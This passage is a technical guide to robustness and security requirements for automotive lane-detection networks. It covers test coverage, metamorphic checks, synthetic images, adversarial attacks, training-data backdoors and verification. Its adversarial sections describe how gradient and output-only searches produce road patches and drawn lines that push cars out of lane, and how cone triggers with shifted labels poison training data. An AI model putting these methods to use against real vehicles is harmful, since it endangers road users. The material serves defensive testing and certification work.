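The BSI table has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Testing each on 598 images without a failure would take more than a million images. The example requires data on "each viable combination", so the developer may remove impossible ones. If sun glare cannot occur in thick fog, the developer can remove 324 combinations, leaving 1,404.

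Shahbeigi and colleagues reduce the number much further for camera faults. Crossing all five of their groups of factors would give about 80 million combinations. They combine factors only within each group, which gives 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations, or 252 in total. This accounts for nearly all of the reduction, since the rules about which faults occur together only cut the third group from 144 to 108. Scratches belong to "use" and sensor saturation to "environment", so the 252 combinations do not include a scratched lens in low sun, where the scratches scatter the light across the road.

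Another option is to require every pair of values to occur at least once. For the BSI table this takes at least 16 combinations, because rain and fog alone form 16 pairs. A set not much larger can cover all the other pairs, including road damage together with traffic, which roughly doubled the fall for GANet. But *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) found little evidence on how many faults such reduced test sets reveal.

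Testing conditions in pairs also misses problems that occur only when three conditions are combined. Hawkins adds extra images at the extremes of each range, and combinations that experts consider hard for human drivers or that earlier automated systems have handled poorly, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. A lane-detection developer can do the same with worn paint, a wet road and low sun, and should include enough images of each such combination to calculate a separate pass rate.

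## Using augmented images in training and testing

"Robustness to data augmentation", one of the five indicators Radlak and colleagues list, can refer to three activities. Developers train a network on altered images so that it learns to cope with variety. They add altered images to the test set when they have too few real images of a condition such as heavy rain. They also alter an image and check that the network's output changes as it should.

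Training on augmented images may improve a network but is not evidence of how well the trained network performs, so it belongs in the development plan. The other two uses, filling gaps in the test data and checking the network's output, produce test evidence and need separate requirements. Images that fill gaps must be realistic, and output checks need a known relation between the original image and the augmented one.

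### Checking how the output changes

Software testers call such a check metamorphic testing. Its advantage is that it needs no labels. *DeepRoad* (2018), which applies it to networks that steer a car, explains the idea with the sine function. A tester who does not know the sine of 0.7 can still check that sin(−0.7) = −sin(0.7). For a lane-detection network, the rule is:

output for the altered image = expected change applied to the output for the original image

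The table gives the expected change for four alterations. The values are for the earlier example camera, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and positions are measured from the camera.

| Alteration | Expected change in the markings |
|---|---|
| Brighter image | None |
| Mirror image | Left and right swap |
| Camera moved 0.1 m to the right | 0.1 m to the left at every distance (10 pixels at 10 m, 2.5 pixels at 40 m) |
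| Camera turned 1° to the right | About 17.5 pixels to the left at every distance (0.17 m at 10 m, 0.70 m at 40 m) |

Sliding the whole image sideways by a fixed number of pixels therefore imitates a turned camera, not one mounted further to the side.

Demanding exact equality would be too strict. *DeepTest* (2017), an earlier study of steering networks, allows deviations within the network's error range on the original images. That gives a less accurate network an easier test, so a safety requirement should set a fixed tolerance ε:

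|x′(Z) − T(x(Z))| ≤ ε

Here x(Z) is the detected position of a marking at distance Z in the original image, x′(Z) is its position in the altered image, and T applies the expected change. The condition must hold for both markings at every distance up to 40 metres. A marking that the network finds in only one of the two images counts as a failure.

Suppose the image is 1,280 pixels wide, the camera is in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane, and the network places the left marking at 40 metres in column 595. After a simulated turn of 1° to the right, the marking should be in column 577.5. A tolerance of 0.05 metres is 1.25 pixels at that distance, so a detection in column 579, which is off by 1.5 pixels or 0.06 metres, fails. The tolerance comes from the accuracy limit of 0.15 metres. If the original detection is within 0.10 metres of the true position, any detection that passes in the altered image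 is within that limit.

Comparing a network's outputs on original and augmented images reveals faults. In *Metamorphic testing harness for the Baidu Apollo perception-camera module*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues brightened one region of a driving scene, and the module's obstacle detections became inconsistent. However, *MarMot* (2023) points out that consistent outputs can still be wrong. A network that follows a tar seam in both the original image and the brighter copy would pass this check.

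The mirror check can reveal a constant error to one side. If a network places every marking 0.3 metres too far left, it does the same in the mirrored image. But mirroring its original output puts the markings 0.3 metres too far right, so the two results differ by 0.6 metres. The developer can therefore find such an error in unlabelled recordings. However, a mirrored German motorway has traffic on the left, so some failures may occur only because the image is outside the ODD.

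The expected change also depends on what the network returns. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) narrows the lane in an image and requires a similar result because the lane's direction has not changed, but a lane-detection network should report that the markings have moved inward. The brightness rule also fails if the image becomes too bright. If concrete has a grey value of 150 and paint 200, multiplying both by 1.8 sets them to the maximum of 255, and the marking disappears.

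Testing a lane-detection network at 1° of camera roll does not show how it performs at 2°. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) tested an aircraft landing system over a range of camera roll and contrast, and required the largest position error in that range to stay within a safe limit. Gradient-based searches for this largest error often found smaller errors than random sampling did. A lane-detection developer who varies only these two parameters can test a fine grid of values instead.

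The study filled the empty corners of rotated images with reflections of the picture to avoid black borders. For lane detection, these reflections could create false lane markings at the edges. Rotating a larger image and cropping out the empty corners is safer.

A network can pass the turned-camera check in pixels while the car still steers wrongly. If the camera has turned by 1° and the software does not account for it, the conversion to metres is off by 0.70 metres at a distance of 40 metres. *MapLightning* (2026) measures the effect of this type of error on map-building networks by adding noise to the camera positions and angles supplied to the software. The largest angle errors reduced the mAP of a method that uses these values from 26.7 to 12.8, and the largest position errors reduced it to 7.5. The mAP of the paper's own network did not drop, because it does not use these values. But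 the images stayed the same, so the result does not show that this network works when the camera has moved.

### Testing with unfamiliar alterations

If the test images are altered in the same way as the training images, a good score may only show that the network has learned those particular alterations. For example, a network trained on fog generated by one program can learn how that program draws fog and still fail in real fog.

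*RESBev*, an add-on for networks that combine images from several cameras into a view from above, is trained and tested on different sets of disturbances. The training set contains fog, brightening, lost frames and two kinds of adversarial attack (FGSM and PGD). The test set contains these five disturbances plus snow, darkening, camera failure, noise and a third attack (C&W). The table shows the percentage overlap between detected and true vehicle areas without and with the add-on.

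| Base network | Clean | Five seen disturbances | Five unseen disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.03 → 33.31 | 9.96 → 29.02 | 9.17 → 28.82 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.70 → 55.91 | 15.53 → 32.80 | 16.01 → 33.11 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.80 → 43.14 | 16.12 → 31.59 | 13.96 → 31.66 |
| BEVFormer | 46.70 → 47.01 | 23.42 → 38.82 | 24.55 → 39.48 |

The gains on unseen disturbances are about as large as those on seen ones, and scores on clean images did not fall. However, some unseen disturbances closely resemble the seen ones. Darkening and brightening both multiply the pixel values, and C&W and PGD both search step by step for harmful pixel changes.

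The add-on predicts the current scene from the previous images and the car's motion, and it probably relies mostly on that prediction rather than on information recovered from the disturbed images. With LSS, all seven natural disturbances give scores between 28.27 and 28.39, although fog and a failed camera remove very different information. In a diagnostic experiment with noise, a version that ignored the current images scored 30.11, while one that used only the current images scored 15.53. A lane-detection network that processes one image at a time makes no prediction from earlier images, so a developer can copy the test design but should not expect the same gains.

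Developers can measure how different two alterations are by comparing how strongly each affects a set of models. *CrowdCC* does this for 23 corruptions and 26 models. If the models rank almost identically under two corruptions, testing both adds little. The closest pair was lens flare and haze, with a rank correlation of 0.94, even though one arises in the lens and the other in the air. A developer who trains on haze should therefore check how similar the two are before counting lens flare as an unfamiliar test.

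A developer can estimate how the network will handle unforeseen conditions by testing it on alterations held back from training. If the developer then trains the final network on all the alterations, the final test needs new ones or, better, real images.

### Training on hard examples

The researchers behind LanEvil++, the simulated benchmark of misleading shadows, reflections and road damage, also propose a training method. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* describes it in four steps:

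1. Select the hard examples, meaning images on which accuracy is below the dataset average.
2. Compute a map of where the network's attention is high or low in each of them.
3. Cut out the regions that overlap too little with the true markings, such as a shadow that attracted high attention.
4. Blend these regions into other training images, putting high-attention regions where attention is low and the reverse.

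This exposes the network to distracting patterns in many places where no marking exists. Accuracy on the misleading scenes rose by an average of 4.23% for LaneATT and UFLD, compared with an average of 1.24% for other methods, including adversarial training and simpler ways of mixing images. If these figures are percentage points, the method recovered most of the roughly 4.9 points that the two networks lose on these scenes. LaneATT was also one or two points more accurate with this method than with the others on some unrelated alterations, such as snow and blur.

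The comparison does not include clean images, so any loss of accuracy on them is unknown, though another experiment in the paper gives some indication. Further training on LanEvil++ images lowered LaneATT's F1 on three real datasets by 0.54 to 1.37 points and raised it on the LanEvil++ test by 8.69 to 14.58 points. That training set contains only clean images, without the misleading features, so much of the improvement must have come from adapting to the simulator's images.

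### Weather from diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, can now add weather to real road images. In *HG-Lane*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 ordinary images from CULane to generate 5,000 each of snow, rain, fog, night and dusk. They combined each image's edges and labelled markings into a line drawing that the diffusion model had to follow, so the original labels remain usable. A second stage adjusted the colours for night and dusk.

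They trained two versions of the lane-detection network CLRNet, one on ordinary images only and the other on an equal number of images that mixed ordinary and generated ones. They then tested both versions on generated images and on 1,000 real images, 200 for each condition. The table shows F1 in percent at an overlap of 0.5, except in the last row.

| Test images | Ordinary training images | Mixed training images |
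|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CULane images | 87.28 | 91.64 |
| Generated test set, overall | 68.89 | 88.49 |
| Generated snow | 51.79 | 84.88 |
| Real images, overall | 53.03 | 68.54 |
| Real snow | 35.41 | 55.65 |
| Real images, overlap of 0.75 | 21.62 | 27.48 |

Training on generated weather clearly helped on real images, and the score on ordinary images rose too. The generated images were much too easy as test data, with an F1 of about 85% on generated snow but 56% on real snow. Part of the gap may come from different roads and cameras. Another likely cause is that the line drawing tells the image generator where to draw the markings, whereas real snow hides them. Zhao and colleagues warn that preserving the labels may introduce some location bias.

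Poor generated images can also worsen a network's performance. When Zhao and colleagues ran the two stages in the wrong order, the markings became invisible in the example images, and a network trained on the results had an F1 of 62.56%, compared with 68.89% without any generated images.

*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) uses a simulator to replay the same drive in clear weather, fog, rain and darkness, then a diffusion model to make the images look more real. Because the cars and pedestrians follow the same paths each time, the images form matched pairs, which also suit a metamorphic check. The developer must still confirm that the diffusion step has not moved the lane markings.

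### Checking realism

In the BSI example for stop signs, the developers have too few images with heavy rain. Hawkins fills such gaps with a simple mathematical model for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and people check random samples of the AI images for relevance and accuracy. The separate verification set also contains augmented images where real ones are unavailable. Different people create that set, but this protects its independence only if they also use different tools.

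The example omits the number of images people check. If they find no fault in 100 randomly chosen images, up to 3% of all the images could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. That is far too many for a requirement that allows the network to fail in 0.5% of images. To rule out a fault rate above 0.5% at the same confidence, people would need to check 598 randomly chosen images and find no fault.

People are also poor judges of whether an image is realistic enough for a network. In the LanEvil++ study, 100 participants rated simulated images 3.89 out of 5 for naturalness and real ones 3.98, yet networks trained on the simulated images did noticeably worse on real roads. Twenty people rated the HG-Lane images 4.15 out of 5.

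*CrowdCC* compares synthetic rain with labelled photographs of real rain by measuring contrast and colour saturation, and synthetic snow with real snow by measuring brightness and saturation. Each synthetic severity must fall between the 10th and 90th percentile of the real values. This rules out implausible images, but an image can have the right contrast and still lack spray or reflections on a wet road. The limits also exclude the most extreme tenth of real weather at each end, which may include the conditions that matter most for safety. The paper notes that its results may not transfer to real photographs.

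A more direct check compares the network's failures on real and synthetic images of the same condition. LanEvil++ did this on a small scale by rebuilding four simulated routes on a model road. At matching positions, LaneATT's accuracy was 71.1% in the simulator and 69.6% on the model road. For a network used in a car, the comparison would need to use real roads and show an equally close match in each type of weather.

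### What an assessor should require

An assessor can accept synthetic images as supporting evidence if the developer meets the following conditions:

- **Separate tools.** The developer records every alteration used in training, with the program and its settings, and tests with different programs and some different types of alteration.
- **Separate source images.** All altered copies of a recording stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Ten versions of one test image count as one independent image, not ten.
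- **Valid labels.** People check enough images to support the required failure rate. If generated snow hides a marking completely, the specification says whether the network should still report it or signal that it cannot.
- **Real images for comparison.** For each condition, the developer shows that the failure rates on real and synthetic images agree within a stated margin, including for large position errors.
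- **Separate results.** If a network passes all of 950 synthetic images but fails 4 of 50 real ones, the combined pass rate is 99.6%, although it fails 8% of the real images.

If no real images of a condition exist, the developer cannot make that comparison. Failures on synthetic images can still reveal weaknesses, but passing a test on them is not enough to include the condition in the ODD.

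## Testing against adversarial attacks

Fog, shadows and tar seams appear by chance, so a developer can test a sample of them and estimate how often the network will fail. An attacker chooses a change that makes it fail, so a weakness that affects one random image in a million can cause a failure in every attack. Tests against attacks therefore search for the most harmful change within stated limits.

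### What the requirement must state

A threat model describes the attacker a system is tested against. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) define one for their tests on simulated cars in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*. Their attacker wants the car to stop or leave its lane, and knows the weights of the network that processes the camera images but nothing about the rest of the software. The attacker can put a printed patch in a public place but cannot alter it later or tamper with the other sensors.

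*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception, distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the network's design and weights, a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, and a grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as the design without the weights. Developers can always run the white-box test because they have their own weights, and they should run it because weights can leak once the car is on sale.

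The requirement must also specify what the attacker may change. Changing pixels between the camera and the network requires access to the car's computer. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) assumes such access in its tests on small robot cars. An attacker with this access can also overwrite the steering command, which in those tests changed the steering by 0.72, against 0.42 for an iterative pixel attack, and took almost no computing time. Pixel changes are therefore mainly useful for measuring how sensitive a network is. The more realistic threats to lane detection are changes to the road surface, which need no access to the car, and changes to the training data.

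The size of the change also needs a limit. For changes to pixels, the limit is usually ε, the most that any single pixel value may change. For example, ε = 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For changes to the road surface, the limit could be an area in square metres, with a list of permitted colours.

Finally, the requirement must define failure. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, count an attack as successful if it moves the car more than 0.735 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds, which they give as the average driver's reaction time. A vehicle 2.13 metres wide, centred in a 3.6-metre lane, touches the lane marking when it has moved 0.735 metres. The time limit also matters because *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* found that success rates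 rose the longer the car drove.

Simulated cars also drift without any attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on driving models that reason in words, therefore subtracts the deviation in an unattacked run and requires the average excess to stay above a threshold for a minimum number of steps. This isolates the effect of the attack, but a safety test should also record the car's absolute position. If the car is already 0.5 metres off centre and the attack adds 0.3 metres, the excess looks harmless even though the wheels may be over the marking.

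### Searching for the worst case

The standard search changes the image in small steps, each in the direction that increases the network's error:

δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(∇L(x + δ)), −ε, +ε)

Here x is the image, δ the change to each pixel, and L the error to increase, for instance the sideways error of the lane centre 20 metres ahead. The gradient ∇L shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the error. The search moves every pixel by α in that direction, and the clip function keeps each pixel's total change within ε. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Because the search can stop before it finds the largest error, testers repeat it from several random starting points and keep the worst result.

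*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that the network still gets right under a fixed attack. In that study, a normally trained image classifier got none of 10,000 images right under a 20-step search. For lane detection, the equivalent is the share of images in which both markings stay within the sideways limit under attack.

An adversarial search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error. A weak search misses the worst changes and makes the network look robust. Nguyen and colleagues' pixel attack had this problem. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 1 in the network's input units, about 57 on the 0–255 scale, but their search took only ten steps of 0.01. It could move each pixel at most 0.1 from its random starting point, a tenth of the limit, so most of the change was random noise.

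Sato and Chen's results show how much the measured loss of accuracy can depend on the method used to search for an attack. The anchor-based network LaneATT had an accuracy of 94% without an attack. With an adversarial patch on the road, its accuracy fell to 87% when the search used only the network's outputs, and to 51% when it used the gradients. The patches had the same size and restrictions on appearance. A developer who ran only the first search would report a loss of 7 points instead of 43.

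Several checks reveal a weak search. As steps and restarts are added, the network's score should eventually stop falling, and a larger ε should never improve it. Gradient search should do more damage than random changes of the same size, which it often failed to do in Theau and Ducoffe's tests. The developer should also try attacks made for other networks. Even a search that passes these checks does not prove that the network is robust, because a proof would have to cover every change within the limit.

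### Four lane detectors under physical attack

Sato and Chen tested the four networks from their 2022 study against three attacks. Two used a grey patch that resembles a dirty road repair. The patch was found using the network's gradients in one attack and only its outputs in the other. The third attack used a line drawn on the road, also found using only the network's outputs.

They measured accuracy on 30 TuSimple clips, attacking each clip once to the left and once to the right. For the driving test, they used 20 motorway recordings, again attacking in both directions, and fed the detected markings to OpenPilot's controller, which steered a simulated car. The lower half of the table gives the share of these 40 scenarios in which the attack moved the car more than 0.735 metres to either side of its unattacked path.

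| | LaneATT (anchors) | SCNN (pixel mask) | UltraFast (rows) | PolyLaneNet (curves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: no attack | 94% | 89% | 87% | 72% |
| Accuracy: patch, gradients | 51% | 58% | 36% | 53% |
| Accuracy: patch, outputs only | 87% | 86% | 83% | 65% |
| Accuracy: drawn line | 78% | 72% | 58% | 68% |
| Attack success: patch, gradients | 98% | 98% | 90% | 78% |
| Attack success: patch, outputs only | 88% | 75% | 48% or 93% | 43% |
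| Attack success: drawn line | 95% | 70% | 93% | 48% |

The paper gives two figures for UltraFast under the output-only patch. The lower one is probably an error, because the success rate in the intended direction alone was 50%.

LaneATT looked the most robust by accuracy, scoring highest in every row except the gradient-based patch. But it was the most vulnerable in the driving test, where a drawn line moved the car in 38 of 40 scenarios. PolyLaneNet had the lowest accuracy without an attack but resisted attacks best in the driving test. Sato and Chen suggest that LaneATT may be sensitive to straight lines on the road because its candidate lines are straight, or that it had adapted too closely to TuSimple's brighter images. They also warn that PolyLaneNet's preference for straight lines helps it on motorways, which are mostly straight.

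The contradiction is weaker than it looks because attack success measures a change from the unattacked path, whereas accuracy under attack also depends on the network's accuracy before the attack. The drawn line lowered LaneATT's accuracy by 16 points and PolyLaneNet's by only 4, which agrees with the driving test. The two tests also used different recordings, and the patch was 3.6 metres wide in one and 5.4 metres in the other.

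PolyLaneNet also looks robust in large part because the searches against it were weak. Lines found by attacking PolyLaneNet succeeded in 48% of scenarios, but lines found by attacking LaneATT succeeded against PolyLaneNet in 90%. If each network is judged by the set of lines that worked best against it, whichever network they came from, the success rates are 95% for LaneATT, 93% for UltraFast, 90% for PolyLaneNet and 83% for SCNN. By the same measure, the gradient-based patches succeed in 88% to 98% of scenarios. These results show that a simple line can mislead all four networks, and they don't support choosing one output type over another on security grounds.

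### From the network to the car

In that simulation, the car had no other source of information about its lane position. In a real car, trackers, maps and other sensors may stop an error before it affects the steering. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025), a survey of 121 papers, notes that a false reading causes harm only if it survives sensor fusion and the later software. Many effects also require the error to persist over several frames.

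Few researchers check whether an attack on one component affects the whole car. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on the AI in self-driving cars, reports that 74.6% of the works it covers tested only the attacked component. It cites a result that an attack can fool an object detector up to 98% of the time without affecting tracking. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found a lack of research on why such attacks fail to affect the whole car.

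Wong and colleagues tested three complete driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in the CARLA simulator. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three. Neither a patch of random noise nor one made without allowing for the simulator's lighting had any effect on TCP.

Patches designed to change the steering fooled the networks, but the cars stayed in their lanes. TCP and NEAT follow the next GPS point on the route if the network's path points too far away from it. When the researchers switched off this rule in TCP, the attack took the car out of its lane. NEAT resisted the attack even without the rule, probably because of its controller. According to the researchers' analysis, the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

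An attack on the car may also fail because the search for it was weak. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative earlier attacks designed to hide objects from a car. None affected the car's driving in a closed loop, but attacks that took the whole system into account did much better. Wong and colleagues partly ruled out a weak search as the explanation by replacing the network's output with a constant left turn. The car still stayed in its lane, so a better patch with the same aim would not have made it leave the lane at that location.

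Nguyen and colleagues' robot cars had no such protection, and the network's output went almost directly to the steering. In each of ten runs per attack, the car drove normally for five seconds and under attack for eight. The table shows the average change in the steering command and the drop in frame rate.

| Attack | Steering change | Loss of frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overwritten steering command | 0.72 | 0.3% |
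| Iterative pixel changes | 0.42 | 68.5% |
| Projected lane lines | 0.27 | 4.0% |
| Dropped frames | Under 0.1 | 74.8% |

The iterative attack ran on the car's own computer and slowed it down, but the slowdown explains little of the steering change, since dropping even more frames had a much smaller effect. The projected lines required no access to the car. The study reports steering commands rather than positions, so it doesn't show how often a car left its lane. The cars also drove at only 1 to 2 metres a second, and their network predicts a target point instead of lane markings.

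Both studies suggest that the outcome of an attack depends heavily on the components between the network and the wheels. The GPS rule does not carry over to lane centring, which usually has no route to follow, although a detailed lane map could serve the same purpose. A developer can adapt the forced-left-turn test by feeding wrong markings directly into the lane tracker, for instance by shifting both markings half a metre for one second. This shows which errors take the car out of its lane, so the attack search can concentrate on them.

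### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can reach the training data can plant a backdoor by adding an object, such as a traffic cone, to some of the images and changing their labels. The network then learns to give a wrong answer whenever that object appears. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) placed such a trigger in 10% of the training images. In one version of the attack, the network learned to shift all markings 60 pixels sideways.

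The physical tests took place on closed roads with 100 images containing cones, and no car was steering. The attack's success rate was 57%, which the study defines as the share of marking points that appeared within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them.

Testing the finished network on clean data cannot reveal the backdoor, because the network behaves normally until the trigger appears. LaneATT's accuracy on clean images was 74.20% after poisoning and 75.01% without it. A developer who has only the poisoned network has no unpoisoned score to compare with the first figure. A test set split off from the same poisoned data would also miss the backdoor, because the shifted markings would match its false labels.

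Repairs after training helped only partly. Fifty further rounds of training on clean data reduced the attack's success rate in digital tests from 74.19% to 63.68%. Removing 400 of the 512 neurons in one layer reduced the success rate to 15.87%, but accuracy fell to 21.19%.

The safeguard should therefore be part of data handling. The triggers look natural, but the labels in this attack are visibly wrong, so independent annotators can find them by relabelling a random sample. To have a 95% probability of including at least one poisoned image, the sample needs 29 images if 10% of the dataset is poisoned and 299 if only 1% is.

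### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is to run the worst-case search during training and teach the network the correct answer for the altered images. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that the basic form of this defence lowers accuracy on clean images and gives only modest accuracy under attack.

*VanillaBench* (2026), which compares adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones, also found that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, the adversarially trained networks scored 50% to 84% on clean images, against 93.58% for the ordinary reference network. Some of that gap comes from different network designs, but a substantial loss remained when the designs matched.

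How much performance a network loses on clean images after adversarial training depends on the method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) retrains two networks that recognise places from photographs. Plain adversarial training lowered their clean performance by 9.5 and 6.9 points after three rounds. The paper's own method lowered it by 4.6 and 4.7 points and reached robust scores of 47.3 and 55.3. Plain training eventually achieved higher robust scores, but with roughly three times the loss in clean performance.

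Clean and robust accuracy can also rise together. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a small classifier scored 92.08% on clean images, 80.44% at ε = 2/255 and 43.45% at ε = 8/255. Giving clean images more weight in training raised its clean accuracy by 0.69 points and its accuracy at 8/255 by 1.40 points. In a larger network, the same change raised clean accuracy by 0.37 points but lowered accuracy at 8/255 by 1.64 points.

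These figures come from other tasks, so a lane-detection developer has to measure how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses, because even a small loss matters. If the training raises the clean failure rate from 0.5% to 1.5% and halves the failure rate under attack from 100% to 50%, total failures fall only if attacks are present for more than about 2% of driving time. If a failure under attack is 100 times as harmful, because it lasts longer and pushes the car in a direction the attacker chose, the threshold drops to 0.02%, or 0.7 seconds in every hour. That is still far more than most cars are likely to encounter.

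### Whether attacks belong in a safety requirement

Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, would leave defences against adversarial attacks out of certification. The ETH Zurich master's thesis, posted online in 2024, takes as its main example a network that locates an aircraft relative to a runway. Valentin argues that adversarial images are carefully constructed and hardly ever arise by chance, so they matter only if someone assumes an adversary. Against an adversary, Valentin would have the developer keep the weights and training data secret and prevent access to the sensors. Valentin also argues that formal defences cover too little and often need too much computation, and that it is unclear what a reasonable requirement for empirical defences would be.

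The last point is a difficulty because a robust accuracy of 45% at 8/255 has no known relation to lane departures per hour. Keeping the network secret is a weaker defence for lane detection, because Sato and Chen designed their drawn lines using only the networks' outputs, and lines made for one network often worked on another. Valentin's own table of prevention strategies lists attacks that use only a network's outputs and change objects in the world as feasible.

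Inputs that mislead a lane-detection network can also arise by chance. Finely tuned pixel patterns plausibly do not, but a stray line on the road can be an attack, a leftover from roadworks or a tyre mark, and the car reacts to it in the same way. The safety requirement should therefore include tests with misleading lines, even if nobody ever attacks the car.

UL 4600 names adversarial vulnerability and, as Pavlitska and colleagues read it, requires rigorous justification of safety claims. A developer who leaves the subject out of the safety case doesn't meet that requirement. Pavlitska and colleagues rate a misleading sticker on a vehicle as a high risk because it could cause a crash and its feasibility is medium, given that the attacker has to be physically close. They acknowledge that these ratings are based on their own judgement, not on incident data.

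Much of the disagreement comes from trying to fit attacks into a safety analysis. ISO 26262 requires an estimate of how often a hazardous situation arises, and nobody can estimate how often someone will decide to attack. A failure rate measured over random images does not help either, because an attacker does not choose images at random.

### A separate security requirement

Pavlitska and colleagues propose running two analyses side by side on the same perception system, a safety analysis under ISO 26262 and a security analysis under ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. ISO/SAE 21434 rates threats by their impact and the feasibility of the attack, so it does not require knowing how often attacks occur. The developer then compares the goals that the two analyses produce. For poisoned data, for example, their security analysis requires monitoring the integrity of the dataset,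 which no accuracy requirement would include.

For lane detection, the security requirements could look like this, with illustrative values:

| Part | Road surface | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone who can reach the road | A data supplier or labeller |
| Knowledge | Network's weights and the car's software | Network's design |
| May change | Up to 20 m² of road, with paint, film or projected light | At least 1% of images and their labels |
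| Test | Strongest of several searches, including attacks made for other networks | Independent relabelling of 299 random images from each supplier |
| Failure | A wheel touches a marking within 2.5 s | Any unexplained shift in a label |
| Limit | No failures in 59 closed-loop scenes | No failures |

If the 59 scenes are a random sample of the ODD and the network passes all of them, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that this attack search succeeds in fewer than 5% of scenes in the ODD. This result does not cover stronger searches, so the developer should repeat the test when researchers publish them.

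The road-surface limit applies to the car, not the network, because none of Sato and Chen's four networks would come close to meeting it alone. The developer can meet it with a lane map, a check against the path of the car ahead, or a monitor that hands control back to the driver in time. The model specification should still include robust accuracy as a reported figure, at several values of ε and with the search settings. If robust accuracy drops suddenly between two versions of the network, the engineers should repeat the closed-loop test.

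This division resolves most of Valentin's objection because the safety thresholds no longer depend on guesses about attackers. It also gives an assessor who follows UL 4600 an argument to examine. The safety case must refer to both sets of requirements. If the car fails the security test, the developer must add protection or justify the remaining risk in the safety case.

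## Proving robustness within a stated bound

A proof gives an upper bound on the worst error across all images within a stated distance of a given one, whereas an attack search tests only some of those images and so gives only a lower bound.

### The property and what a proof covers

For a classifier, Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, state the property as follows:

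for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

Here x is the original image, x′ any altered version, and f gives a score for each class, of which argmax picks the highest. The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is usually the largest change to any single pixel value. A lane-detection network returns positions instead of classes, so the property becomes:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: |pᵢ(x′) − pᵢ(x)| ≤ τᵢ for every lane point i

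pᵢ is the column in which the network places lane point i, at a fixed image row, and τᵢ is the limit in pixels. With the example camera, a limit of 0.05 metres shrinks from 5 pixels at a distance of 10 metres to 1.25 pixels at 40. A marking that disappears must count as a violation. As with metamorphic checks, a consistently wrong output still passes. Replacing pᵢ(x) with the labelled position, and τᵢ with the accuracy limit of 0.15 metres, closes that gap.

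The form of the network's output affects how easily a tool can check robustness within the stated bound. If the network returns polynomial coefficients, each position on the lane line is a weighted sum of them, which the tool can bound directly. If it returns a pixel mask, separate software groups the pixels into lines, so a proof about the mask does not bound the line's position.

A proof for one image at ε = 2/255 covers every way of changing each pixel value by up to two steps, but not changes of three steps, fog, a stray line on the road or the next image from the camera. Developers therefore repeat the proof on many test images and report the share for which it succeeds, called the certified robustness. Suppose that out of 1,000 images a tool proves the property for 700, finds a counterexample for 200 and runs out of time on 100. The property therefore holds for between 70% and 80% of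 the images.

### Bounding every layer and splitting cases

The first method computes the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer. Consider a toy network with one input x, the change in one pixel's brightness, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It has two neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x + 0.5), h₂ = max(0, x), y = 2h₁ − 4h₂

The output y is how many pixels a lane point lies to the right of its labelled column. It is 1 in the unaltered image (x = 0) and must stay between −1.25 and 1.25.

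1. **Plain ranges.** h₁ lies between 0 and 1.5 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y lies between −4 and 3. This decides nothing, because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which no single x produces.
2. **Straight-line bounds.** The tool encloses each neuron between two lines in x. For the upper limit on y it uses h₁ ≤ 0.75(x + 1) and h₂ ≥ αx, where α may be any number from 0 to 1. With α = 0.375, the terms in x cancel and y ≤ 1.5. Similar lines give y ≥ −1, so the lower limit is proved and the upper one is still open.
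3. **Case splitting.** The tool splits at the point where h₂ switches on. If x ≥ 0, then y = 1 − 2x, which is at most 1. If x < 0, then h₂ = 0 and h₁ is below 0.5, so y is below 1. Both cases meet the limit, which completes the proof.

The verifier α,β-CROWN works this way on real networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier adjusts the lines by gradient ascent (the α) and builds the conditions from each split into the bounds (the β). It handles many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. The difficulty is that each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons give up to about a billion. A larger ε increases the number of such neurons.

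### Averaging over random noise

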